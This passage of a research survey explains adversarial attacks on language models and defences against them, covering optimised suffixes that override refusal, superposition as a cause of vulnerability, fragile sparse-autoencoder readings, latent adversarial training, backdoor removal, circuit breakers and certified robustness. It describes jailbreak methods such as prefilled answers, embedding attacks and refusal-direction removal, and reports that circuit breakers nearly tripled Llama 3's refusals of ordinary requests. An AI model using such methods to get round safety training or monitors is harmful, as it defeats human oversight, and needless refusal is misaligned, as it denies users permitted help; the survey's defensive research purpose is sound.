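| List of points, tokens | 86.8% | 67.8% |
| List of points, embeddings | 98.4% | 99.4% |

The suffixes for lists overrode refusal even though the researchers had optimised them only on harmless examples. The suffixes for poems had little effect on Llama 2's refusals, so a suffix can carry a recognisable feature without working as an attack. The list suffixes may have worked better partly because they affected the model more strongly. With the list suffix made of embeddings, the model's last representation correlated with its representation of the suffix alone (0.78), whereas with the corresponding poem suffix it correlated with the representation of the request alone (0.95). On Mistral-7B, which has weaker refusal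 training, suffixes for both styles succeeded on at least two thirds of the harmful requests.

Zhao and colleagues then did the reverse, optimising suffixes on harmful requests and adding them to harmless ones to see whether the answers had anything in common. One suffix made the model write about basic programming, and another made it repeat itself. They found these examples by looking through many suffixes, and they acknowledge that not all of them had a visible effect. Those without one may carry no feature, or one that people do not recognise, so the examples do not show how often the explanation holds.

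The analogy with images is only partial. In the image experiment, the altered pixels contained patterns that helped a new classifier label ordinary pictures. An equivalent text experiment would add attack strings to many texts, relabel the texts with wrong answers, train a new model on them, and test it on ordinary text. Zhao and colleagues instead showed that a suffix can produce a style, such as a list of points, which people can easily recognise. Ilyas and colleagues studied patterns that people do not notice.

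The trigger word "nobody", which makes classifiers reject entailments, is a closer match in one respect because it exploits a real dataset artefact. But a person can see why the word is a cue once someone points it out.

### How a model can store more features than it has dimensions

The other explanation concerns the model's internal vectors, and it uses "feature" in a different sense. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use the word for a property of the input that a model represents as a direction, such as whether a text is in French. If feature i has direction vᵢ and strength aᵢ, the representation is the sum

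h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

A space with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition means storing more than d features by using directions that are not all perpendicular. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which must score more than 128,000 tokens from a vector with 4,096 entries.

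The cost is interference. If every direction has length 1, the model can estimate the strength of feature j from the dot product

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. Each one adds an error in proportion to its overlap with feature j. The errors usually stay small if only a few features are active at once, which is why superposition works best for features that are rarely present.

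Take three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two directions is −0.5, so the estimate for feature 1 is a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃. Suppose the next layer treats feature 1 as present if this estimate is above 0.55, and an attacker can change each strength by at most 0.1.

| Change | Strengths of the three features | Estimate for feature 1 |
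|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7, 0, 0 | 0.7 |
| Feature 1 only | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.6 |
| All three features | 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 |

Changing feature 1 alone does not lower the estimate below the threshold, but adding small changes to the other two features does. In a three-dimensional model with perpendicular directions, the last estimate would be 0.6 and the attack would fail.

With more features, the small contributions can add up to a large one. If 999 other features each overlap feature 1 by 0.05, changing every feature by 0.01 in the most harmful direction moves the estimate by about 0.51. The change to feature 1 accounts for only 0.01 of this. The advantage of changing many features depends on how the attacker is limited. If the limit applies to the total length of the change instead of the change to each feature, the best attack on all 1,000 features moves the estimate less than twice as far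 as an attack on feature 1 alone.

The three-feature example also shows why the model relies on few features being active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the three directions add up to zero, so if all three features are equally strong, the representation is the same as when none is present, and no later layer could distinguish the two cases.

### Evidence from small networks and image classifiers

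Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress artificial inputs into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them. They made the features rarer to encourage superposition, and attacked each network with changes to its inputs of up to 10% of the average length of an input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition developed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The researchers hesitated to say how far superposition explains attacks on real models, since other theories explain them without it.

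Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 100 features, 20 dimensions and a more standard gradient attack. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, but it dipped when the network arranged its features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number. Making features rarer also changes the test inputs, although Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have hidden the trend rather than created it.

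Stevinson and colleagues designed a task in which they could calculate the best attack in advance. Each group of input numbers was evidence for one class, and the correct class was the one with the largest total. The network had to compress this evidence into fewer dimensions than there were classes. The researchers used the directions it learned to predict which inputs an attacker should raise or lower. Attacks found by gradient search matched the prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network instead had one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attack attempts succeeded.

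They also tested whether attacks transfer between networks that arrange their features similarly. They trained several networks from different random starting weights and varied how strongly the evidence for different classes was correlated in the data. With no correlations, each network learned a different arrangement, and 5% of attacks transferred. With correlations linking all the classes, the networks learned almost the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

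Stevinson and colleagues then trained transformers to classify images, narrowing the representation just before the final layer, and measured whether overlaps between the classes' directions predicted the side effects of an attack. For example, an attack that changed the model's answer from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the representation had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. The two-dimensional model, which gave the clearest evidence, was so compressed that its accuracy without attacks was 58.7%, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional model. Attacks on the ten-dimensional model also succeeded, though overlaps explained little about them. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a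 model vulnerable but not necessary.

### Looking for interference in language models

In Stevinson and colleagues' experiments, the directions are known because each one corresponds to a class. The middle layers of a language model have no such labels. The usual tool for finding features there is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on a model's stored representations. It converts a representation h into a much longer vector z and then tries to rebuild h from it:

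z = φ(Ah + b)
ĥ = Dz + c

The function φ sets most entries of z to zero, and training adjusts A, b, D and c to make ĥ close to h. Each column of D is a candidate feature direction, and the corresponding entry of z is its strength. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that these features are easier to interpret than directions found by other methods. Researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

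Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to examine ResNet18, an image classifier. If attacks work through interference, attacked images should activate more features. In the last group of layers, a multi-step attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while a weaker one-step attack raised it only to 128. But images that are unusual for other reasons might also activate more features. Gorton and Lewis also had no way to change the amount of superposition in a real model and see whether its vulnerability changed.

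In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for interference in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. They paired features with unrelated meanings but overlapping directions, then added one feature's direction to the model's internal vectors. This made words associated with the other feature more likely, and the effect grew with the overlap. Some effect is expected, because adding a vector automatically increases the component along every direction it overlaps, but the experiment usefully shows that this increase reached the model's output.

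The results of a stronger version of the intervention are harder to explain by interference. Gong and colleagues calculated how the words that most activated a feature affected the layer's neurons, and added these gradient vectors instead. The effects were about ten times larger but depended much less on the overlap. Vectors from unrelated features also worked better than the target feature's own vector. Vectors based on features shared by the two small models also influenced Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. These results suggest that different models share some unexpected connections between concepts, but most of the tests changed internal vectors, not the text.

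*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) studied text attacks on 380 pairs of open models ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Attacks that override refusals transferred more reliably between models whose representations placed the same prompts close together. No pair with very similar representations had poor transfer, though some strong attacks also transferred between dissimilar models. The correlation fits both explanations, since models with similar representations may share fragile features as well as overlapping directions.

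### When one word changes the list of features

Sparse autoencoders can also be attacked. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, adapted the gradient search for adversarial suffixes to change the active features instead of the model's answer. Each attack could replace or add only one token. They tested Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Llama 3 8B on short texts, such as requests, news headlines and film reviews. They added "The previous sentence is about" after each text and read the features at the last token.

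In Gemma 2 9B, changing one token left only about 20% to 30% of the originally active features active. The researchers also tried to make the features of one text, such as a harmful request, resemble those of an unrelated text, such as a harmless prompt. One token nearly doubled the share of features that the two texts had in common.

They then checked whether the underlying model still represented the general subject of each text. They trained linear probes on its representations to detect whether a request was harmful, whether a headline was about business, whether a review was positive, or whether a text concerned the arts. Across three models and four datasets, the attacks raised the probes' miss rate by at most 4.5 percentage points. The models' summaries of the altered texts rarely mentioned the inserted token.

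Li and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder is fragile and the model is mostly stable. The results support this for the broad subject of a text, but each probe tests only one property. Changing one word in a headline of five to ten tokens can alter most of its meaning and still leave it a business headline, and some features should then change. The probes also do not measure how far the representation moved in other directions, so they do not establish that the whole model was stable.

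A test with synonyms is more informative, because the meaning should stay almost the same. GPT-4.1-mini produced 50 versions of each text with one word replaced by a synonym. The share of active features in common with the original fell to 66–73%, but none of the strongest features that the researchers tracked switched off, so the changes were probably concentrated among weaker features. The measure counts every active feature equally, so a weak feature that drops just below the threshold counts as much as the loss of the strongest one. Some features may also represent particular words, and those should change when the word is replaced.

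Much of the instability therefore seems to come from the measuring tool, or from the way researchers score it. The same data can also have more than one reasonable description. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that an autoencoder can reconstruct representations accurately without finding the features the model uses.

However, changes in feature readings can come from the language model rather than the autoencoder. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) kept the autoencoder fixed while compressing the language model's weights. Feature readings changed in ways that could be missed by perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts text on average. To separate the two possibilities in Li and colleagues' experiment, researchers could measure how far the original representation moved, then replace it with the autoencoder's reconstruction and check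 whether the model's answers changed in the same way. Anyone who monitors a model through such features should first test whether the readings stay stable under small changes to the text.

### Where the two explanations make different predictions

Several of the best-known findings fit more than one explanation. Gorton and Lewis, for example, can explain the relabelling experiment without fragile features in the data. If an attack works by activating many useful features that interfere with one another, a new classifier could learn real patterns from those features. Other tests would give different results depending on which explanation is right.

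| Test | If attacks use fragile features in the data | If attacks use overlapping directions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the fragile features from the training data | The model becomes robust | The model stays vulnerable if its remaining features still overlap |
| Give the model more dimensions for the same features | The model stays vulnerable | The model becomes harder to attack |
| Attack two models that use the same features in different arrangements | The attack transfers | The attack usually fails on one of them |
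| Look up the words of a successful text attack in the training data | They predict the wrong answer | They may have no connection with it |

Ilyas and colleagues ran a version of the test in the top row. They built a training set that kept mainly the features used by an attack-resistant classifier, and a new classifier trained on it in the ordinary way remained fairly accurate under attack. This result supports the fragile-features explanation, but the new classifier may also have needed less superposition because it had fewer features to represent. Stevinson and colleagues' results with small networks support the overlapping-directions explanation on the second and third tests. Every attack failed when the networks had one dimension per class, and most attacks did not transfer between networks that arranged their directions differently. Their task had no hidden cues for the networks to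 learn, so the experiments could not show whether fragile features matter too.

In a real model, extra dimensions may not reduce overlap, because the model can use them to store more features. A fair test would have to hold the number of features constant, which researchers cannot yet do in a language model.

Looking up the words gives different results for different attacks. The entailment triggers fit the fragile-feature explanation, but many of the question-answering triggers and optimised suffixes have no obvious link to the wrong answer. These could work through overlapping directions, or through patterns in the training data that nobody has found. If overlap is the cause, a model retrained on the same data but with its features arranged differently should resist the same string.

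## Training models to resist attack, and what it changes inside them

If attacks exploit fragile or overlapping features, a developer can try to train a model that depends less on those features. The standard method is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked inputs. Later methods attack the model's hidden layers during training or change the representations that lead to harmful answers.

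### Training on the worst permitted change

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights θ to lower its average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training lowers the average loss after an attacker has made the most harmful permitted change δ to each example:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here y is the correct label and ε limits the size of the change. No formula gives the worst change for a large network, so each training step searches for it:

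1. Start with a small random δ.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, and move δ a short distance in that direction.
3. If δ is now longer than ε, shorten it to ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times, then update the weights to lower the loss at x + δ.

Suppose a classifier labels an input x positive when the score w·x is above zero, with w = (3, 4). A positive example x = (1, 0.5) scores 5. If the attacker can move x a distance of at most ε = 0.5, the most harmful change is (−0.3, −0.4), which lowers the score to 2.5. An ordinary training step adds a multiple of (1, 0.5) to w, while an adversarial step adds a multiple of (0.7, 0.1). A much smaller share of the adversarial update goes to the second weight, because the attack nearly erases the second entry of x.

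Adversarial training covers only the input changes the developer thought to include. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, point out that nobody can list in advance every change that leaves the correct answer the same. Developers therefore train against the attacks they know about, and attackers look for others.

### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

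When developers train a model on rewritten text, someone generally has to read each new version to check that the original label is still correct. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, avoided this problem by adding small perturbations to the embeddings. They assumed that a small enough perturbation would not change the meaning.

They also made the training more efficient. A search with K steps needs K passes through the network, and each pass can provide a gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost. Standard adversarial training uses only the gradient at the final perturbation. FreeLB averages the gradients from all K passes and then updates the weights once, which approximately minimises

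the average of [ (1/K) Σ L(f(X + δₜ; θ), y) ]

where X is the text's embeddings, δₜ is the perturbation after t search steps, and the sum runs from t = 0 to K − 1. The model therefore trains on a series of increasingly harmful versions of each text.

FreeLB raised the smaller BERT's score on the GLUE language tests from 78.3 to 79.4. An ensemble of seven RoBERTa-Large models per task, trained with FreeLB, scored 88.8, while the published RoBERTa result was 88.5. For single RoBERTa models, most of the benefit came on two small datasets, where scores rose from 85.6 to 88.1 and from 67.6 to 71.1. In image classifiers, adversarial training instead lowers ordinary accuracy, by as much as 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet.

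Zhu and colleagues also measured how much a perturbation could raise the loss near texts that the models classified correctly. On three datasets, the largest increase they found was 41% to 77% smaller after FreeLB than after ordinary fine-tuning. They describe an attacker who perturbs embeddings as strictly stronger than one who edits text, but this is true only if ε is large enough to cover the distance between the embeddings of real words. They kept ε small to preserve meaning. The results show that the models behave more smoothly around each text, but they don't establish resistance to synonym substitution, because the models were not tested against attacks such as TextFooler.

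FreeLB is still in use, though some alternatives take less compute. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports the same score with FreeLB as with a simpler penalty on inconsistent predictions. The team dropped FreeLB when they moved to a larger model because of the extra training time.

### Perturbing the hidden layers

Latent adversarial training adds the perturbation to a hidden layer instead of the embeddings. The idea is that hidden layers represent more abstract properties of a text, so one perturbation there may stand in for many different attacks on the wording.

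Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a specific goal. Let h be the hidden representations of a harmful request and g the layers above them. The attacker chooses the permitted δ that minimises

L(g(h + δ), harmful answer)

and the model then learns to refuse in spite of that δ, by minimising

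L(g(h + δ), refusal)

In an earlier version, the attacker only tried to make the desired answer less likely. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers at once, at the positions of the request but not of the answer. They also trained on ordinary conversations to limit side effects. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| | Original model | With extra refusal training | With perturbed embeddings and hidden layers as well |
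|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (rewritten request) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilled answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG suffix | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Extra refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement on the second and third attacks. The last column also combines two kinds of perturbation, so it does not show how much the hidden layers contributed. On Llama 2 7B, perturbing only the embeddings during training had already cut every attack's success rate to 4.3% or less, which left little room for further gains.

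The method needed about nine times as much computation as refusal training alone, while a rival method that runs GCG searches during training needed more than 6,500 times as much. Sheshadri and colleagues could still get harmful answers by presenting a request as a question about history.

Two other experiments test the method on behaviour that ordinary fine-tuning tends to leave in place. Five models had backdoors, secret phrases that switched off their safety training. Standard preference training did little to remove the backdoors, but adding latent perturbations worked on all five, even when the researchers did not know the phrase and knew only roughly what kind of harmful answer it produced.

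The gains were smaller for unlearning. Repeated training on two examples of the forgotten material closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model after ordinary unlearning, and 59.9% after unlearning with latent perturbations. Most of the forgotten ability still came back, whereas models pretrained on filtered data resisted much longer retraining. Sheshadri and colleagues accordingly say their results support, but do not confirm, the idea that the method removes the parts of the network responsible for harmful behaviour.

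### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reasoned that many different prompts can lead to a harmful answer, but that the model must pass through certain internal states to write one. Their method, circuit breakers, trains the model to replace those states with unrelated ones rather than to resist particular attacks.

The training uses a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. Let h₀ be the copy's representation of a text and h the representation in the model being trained. On harmful texts, the loss is

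max(0, cos(h, h₀))

which is zero once the new representation is perpendicular to the old one. If h₀ is (3, 4), then h = (4, 3) gives a loss of 0.96 and h = (4, −3) gives zero. On harmless texts and refusals, the loss is the distance ‖h − h₀‖, which keeps the representation where it was. Training begins with all the weight on the first loss and ends with equal weight on both.

In models with strong refusal training, a harmful request normally produces the internal state of a refusal. This was a practical problem, so Zou and colleagues often removed the request and trained on the harmful answer alone.

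| | Mistral 7B, before and after | Llama 3 8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Average success over nine attacks and plain requests | 76.7% → 9.8% | 38.1% → 3.8% |
| Prefilled answer | 95.0% → 4.9% | 84.9% → 3.3% |
| Attack on the embeddings | 92.1% → 15.7% | 80.4% → 9.6% |
| MT-Bench (conversation quality, out of 10) | 7.60 → 7.53 | 8.05 → 8.00 |
| Ordinary user requests refused | 2.0% → 3.4% | 2.2% → 6.2% |

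The models lost little of their general ability, but Llama 3 refused almost three times as many ordinary requests, an increase that the benchmark scores don't reflect.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, overturned the result for embeddings. A better version of the attack succeeded 100% of the time on both models, so they could still produce the harmful answers. The attack requires the model's weights, and it also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers.

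### What a guarantee covers

All these results depend on the attacks that researchers tried. Certified robustness instead provides a proof. For each word wᵢ in a text, the developer specifies a set S(wᵢ) of permitted substitutes. A certificate guarantees that the classifier gives the same label to every text made by keeping each word or replacing it with one from its set. For the twenty-word sentence with ten substitutes per word, the guarantee covers all 7 × 10²⁰ versions.

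There are too many combinations of substitute words to check one by one, so the proof uses bounds. Suppose a classifier adds up a score for each word and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. In "superb plot, slow", the scores are 1.5, 0.2 and −0.2. If the lowest scores among the permitted substitutes are 0.9, −0.3 and −0.4, no combination can total less than 0.2, so adding these three numbers is enough to certify the label.

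For a neural network, the same method calculates the highest and lowest value that each number in a layer could take, then uses those limits to bound the next layer. The bounds get looser with each layer. Suppose h can be anywhere from −1 to 1, and a later layer computes h − h. The answer is always zero, but a method that bounds the two terms separately allows anything from −2 to 2. Transformers produce many such cases because each layer adds the output of attention to the vector it was calculated from. Attention also multiplies uncertain numbers together. After dozens of layers, the limits can be too wide to rule anything out.

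A certificate also depends on the quality of its lists of substitutes. If a list contains a bad synonym, the classifier must ignore a real change in meaning. The proof does not cover good synonyms missing from the lists, or paraphrases, added sentences and changes in word order. Certifying chat models is a further problem because their answers have no single correct label.

Another approach treats the model as a black box and combines its answers to many randomly altered copies of the input. *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (2023) gives a proof of this kind for a block of adjacent tokens inserted into a prompt. The defence randomly deletes parts of the prompt and checks how often the model refuses what is left. The proof separates copies that still contain some inserted tokens from copies that contain none, because the attacker cannot influence the second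 group.

This works best for short insertions. If each token had an even chance of being deleted, a three-token insertion would disappear completely from one copy in eight, but a twenty-token insertion from about one in a million. The guarantee does not cover word substitutions, which can be scattered throughout the text.

### Training against one attack and facing another

Adversarial training offers no guarantee, so its value depends on whether it also helps against attacks the model has not seen. Tamber and colleagues tested this on three kinds of model that score texts: retrievers, which search a large collection; rerankers, which sort the results; and reward models, which judge chat models' answers. A successful attack on these models is easy to define. For example, an attack on a reranker succeeds if it puts an irrelevant passage at the top of the results.

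For most attacks, they added a penalty to the ordinary loss whenever the attacked text x′ scored higher than the original:

max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²

The table shows success rates on rerankers, with the average number of edits in brackets.

| Training | Random typos and word edits | HotFlip token swaps | Unrelated sentence inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (62) | 21.1% |
| Random edits | 75.6% (270) | 95.2% (106) | 23.0% |
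| HotFlip | 85.2% (202) | 88.3% (178) | 21.8% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 91.1% (168) | 97.6% (76) | 20.1% |
| Inserted text | 96.2% (112) | 100% (52) | 0.2% |
| All four | 80.8% (273) | 94.5% (151) | 0.3% |

Training on one kind of edit gave some protection against other edits, but almost none against inserted sentences. Training on inserted text nearly eliminated failures on inserted sentences, but made the rerankers slightly easier to attack with edits. For reward models, it also made attacks with edits harder. Combining the four methods gave the broadest protection, and accuracy on ordinary searches rose from 61.5 to 62.4.

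The edit attacks have high success rates partly because the attacker can take up to 512 steps and does not have to preserve the text's meaning. The number of edits is therefore more informative than the success rate.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found a similar limit when they moved the attack elsewhere in the text. They trained classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters to resist GCG strings at the end of an email. The larger models kept most of their resistance when the string came 90% of the way through, while the smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted a string at the beginning. Jia and Liang's retrained system had also failed when the distracting sentence moved to the start of the paragraph.

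### Larger models and longer reasoning

Making a model larger does not by itself reliably protect it from attack. In Howe and colleagues' tests without adversarial training, GCG fooled the smallest model on almost every film review and the largest on fewer than 20%. On spam detection, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to identify the longer of two words.

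Larger models learned more from each attacked example. They needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of resistance, but more computation in total. At every size tested, if the defender doubled the training, an attacker could cancel the benefit with less than twice the effort. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

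Results for chat models are also mixed. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports that larger models take more resources to attack but are not correspondingly more robust. When Zhang and colleagues inserted a distracting arithmetic problem into general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-4B answered 16.8% correctly, while the larger Qwen3-8B answered fewer than 1% correctly. Training on examples of such attacks improved robustness by more than 50 points on difficult distractors, so models of this size can learn to resist them better.

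More reasoning time can help models resist attacks, even without adversarial training. Zaremba and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini arithmetic problems with text that the models had been told to ignore, such as text meant to make them answer 42. The attacks worked less often as the models did more reasoning, and in many cases the success rate approached zero.

The benefit was much less consistent for harmful requests, because the rules were less clear. An attacker could often word a request so that answering it did not obviously break the rules, and further reasoning did not help the model in those cases. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time but cannot fix a vague one.

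*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, but only when the attacker could not see the reasoning. When the attacker could see it, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already fairly robust, for instance from adversarial training. If so, extra reasoning would add to adversarial training rather than replace it.

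Nearly all of these experiments tested defences against attacks chosen in advance. But researchers found in 2025 that attackers who adapt to a defence usually defeat it.

### Steadier representations or blocked routes?

A model could resist attacks because it represents meaning more consistently, or because training has blocked particular ways of making it fail. Measurements inside the model help distinguish these explanations.

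The best evidence that adversarial training improves representations comes from BERT. In *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?*, Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang (2021) fine-tuned the model on four classification tasks, with and without perturbed embeddings, and then tested what it still represented about grammar.

| Test (and fine-tuning task) | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After adversarial fine-tuning |
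|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right pronoun, such as "himself" or "themselves" (news topics) | 95.3% | 65.0% | 90.7% |
| Grammatical links that a linear probe finds in the last layer (film reviews) | 79.3% | 66.6% | 74.2% |

Adversarial training also made the classifiers depend more on word order. When the researchers shuffled the words in a test of whether sentences were subjective, accuracy fell to 81.2% for the classifier with ordinary fine-tuning and to 72.6% for the one with adversarial fine-tuning. In the ordinary classifiers, a few words, such as those expressing sentiment, strongly influenced the representations of all the others. Perturbing the embeddings during training weakened that influence. This fits the results on word-overlap shortcuts, where pretrained BERT encoded grammar that the fine-tuned classifier did not use.

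The pretrained model still did better on most of the tests, so adversarial training mainly preserved existing knowledge. Ebrahimi and colleagues chose the perturbation size based on performance on the grammar test in the first row, which favours the adversarially trained models on that test. The probe in the second row is better evidence, though it comes from one fine-tuning run per task. The team did not measure whether rewording the text changed the representations.

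Measurements of chat models give more support to the idea that training blocks particular routes of attack. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova et al., 2025) compared three versions of Llama 2 7B. After latent adversarial training, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in how the model's activations differed between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% after training with perturbed embeddings. Latent adversarial training had concentrated the refusal signal in fewer directions.

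Abbas and colleagues then removed each model's own refusal direction. Afterward, the model with latent training refused 16.9% of harmful requests, the original model 20.4%, and the model trained on perturbed embeddings 38.1%. They conclude that latent training made the model more vulnerable to this attack, but the confidence intervals for the first two figures overlap. The direction taken from the latent-trained model was the most effective against all three models, which suggests that the training made refusal easier to locate. The study used an earlier, untargeted form of latent training at a single layer, so Sheshadri and colleagues' version might behave differently.

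Zou and colleagues found that in Llama 3 with circuit breakers, the representation of a prefilled harmful answer began to differ sharply from the original model's at layer 10, one of the two layers they had trained. How well the training protected against a category of harm depended largely on how similar that category was to those in the training data. A model with a more general representation of harm would probably have depended less on those examples.

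They also tried leaving the model unchanged and stopping its answer whenever a small non-linear probe detected harm. Across five tests on Llama 3, this reduced average attack success from 32.6% to 6.8%. Circuit breakers reduced it to 3.1% at the same rate of refusing ordinary requests. The attacks were not designed to fool the probe. Even so, the original representations must have contained most of the information needed to recognise harmful answers. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) similarly finds internal signals of harm that remain when an attack succeeds. Circuit breakers seem to work mainly by making such information affect the output, and much less by teaching the model what is harmful.

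Neither set of measurements directly tests whether the representation of a fact or a sentence has become more stable. Haller and colleagues trained probes on original and reworded true and false statements, and researchers could train new probes in the same way before and after adversarial training. If adversarial training improved the representation of meaning, the probes trained after it should lose less accuracy on new wording, including kinds of rewording that the adversarial training never used.
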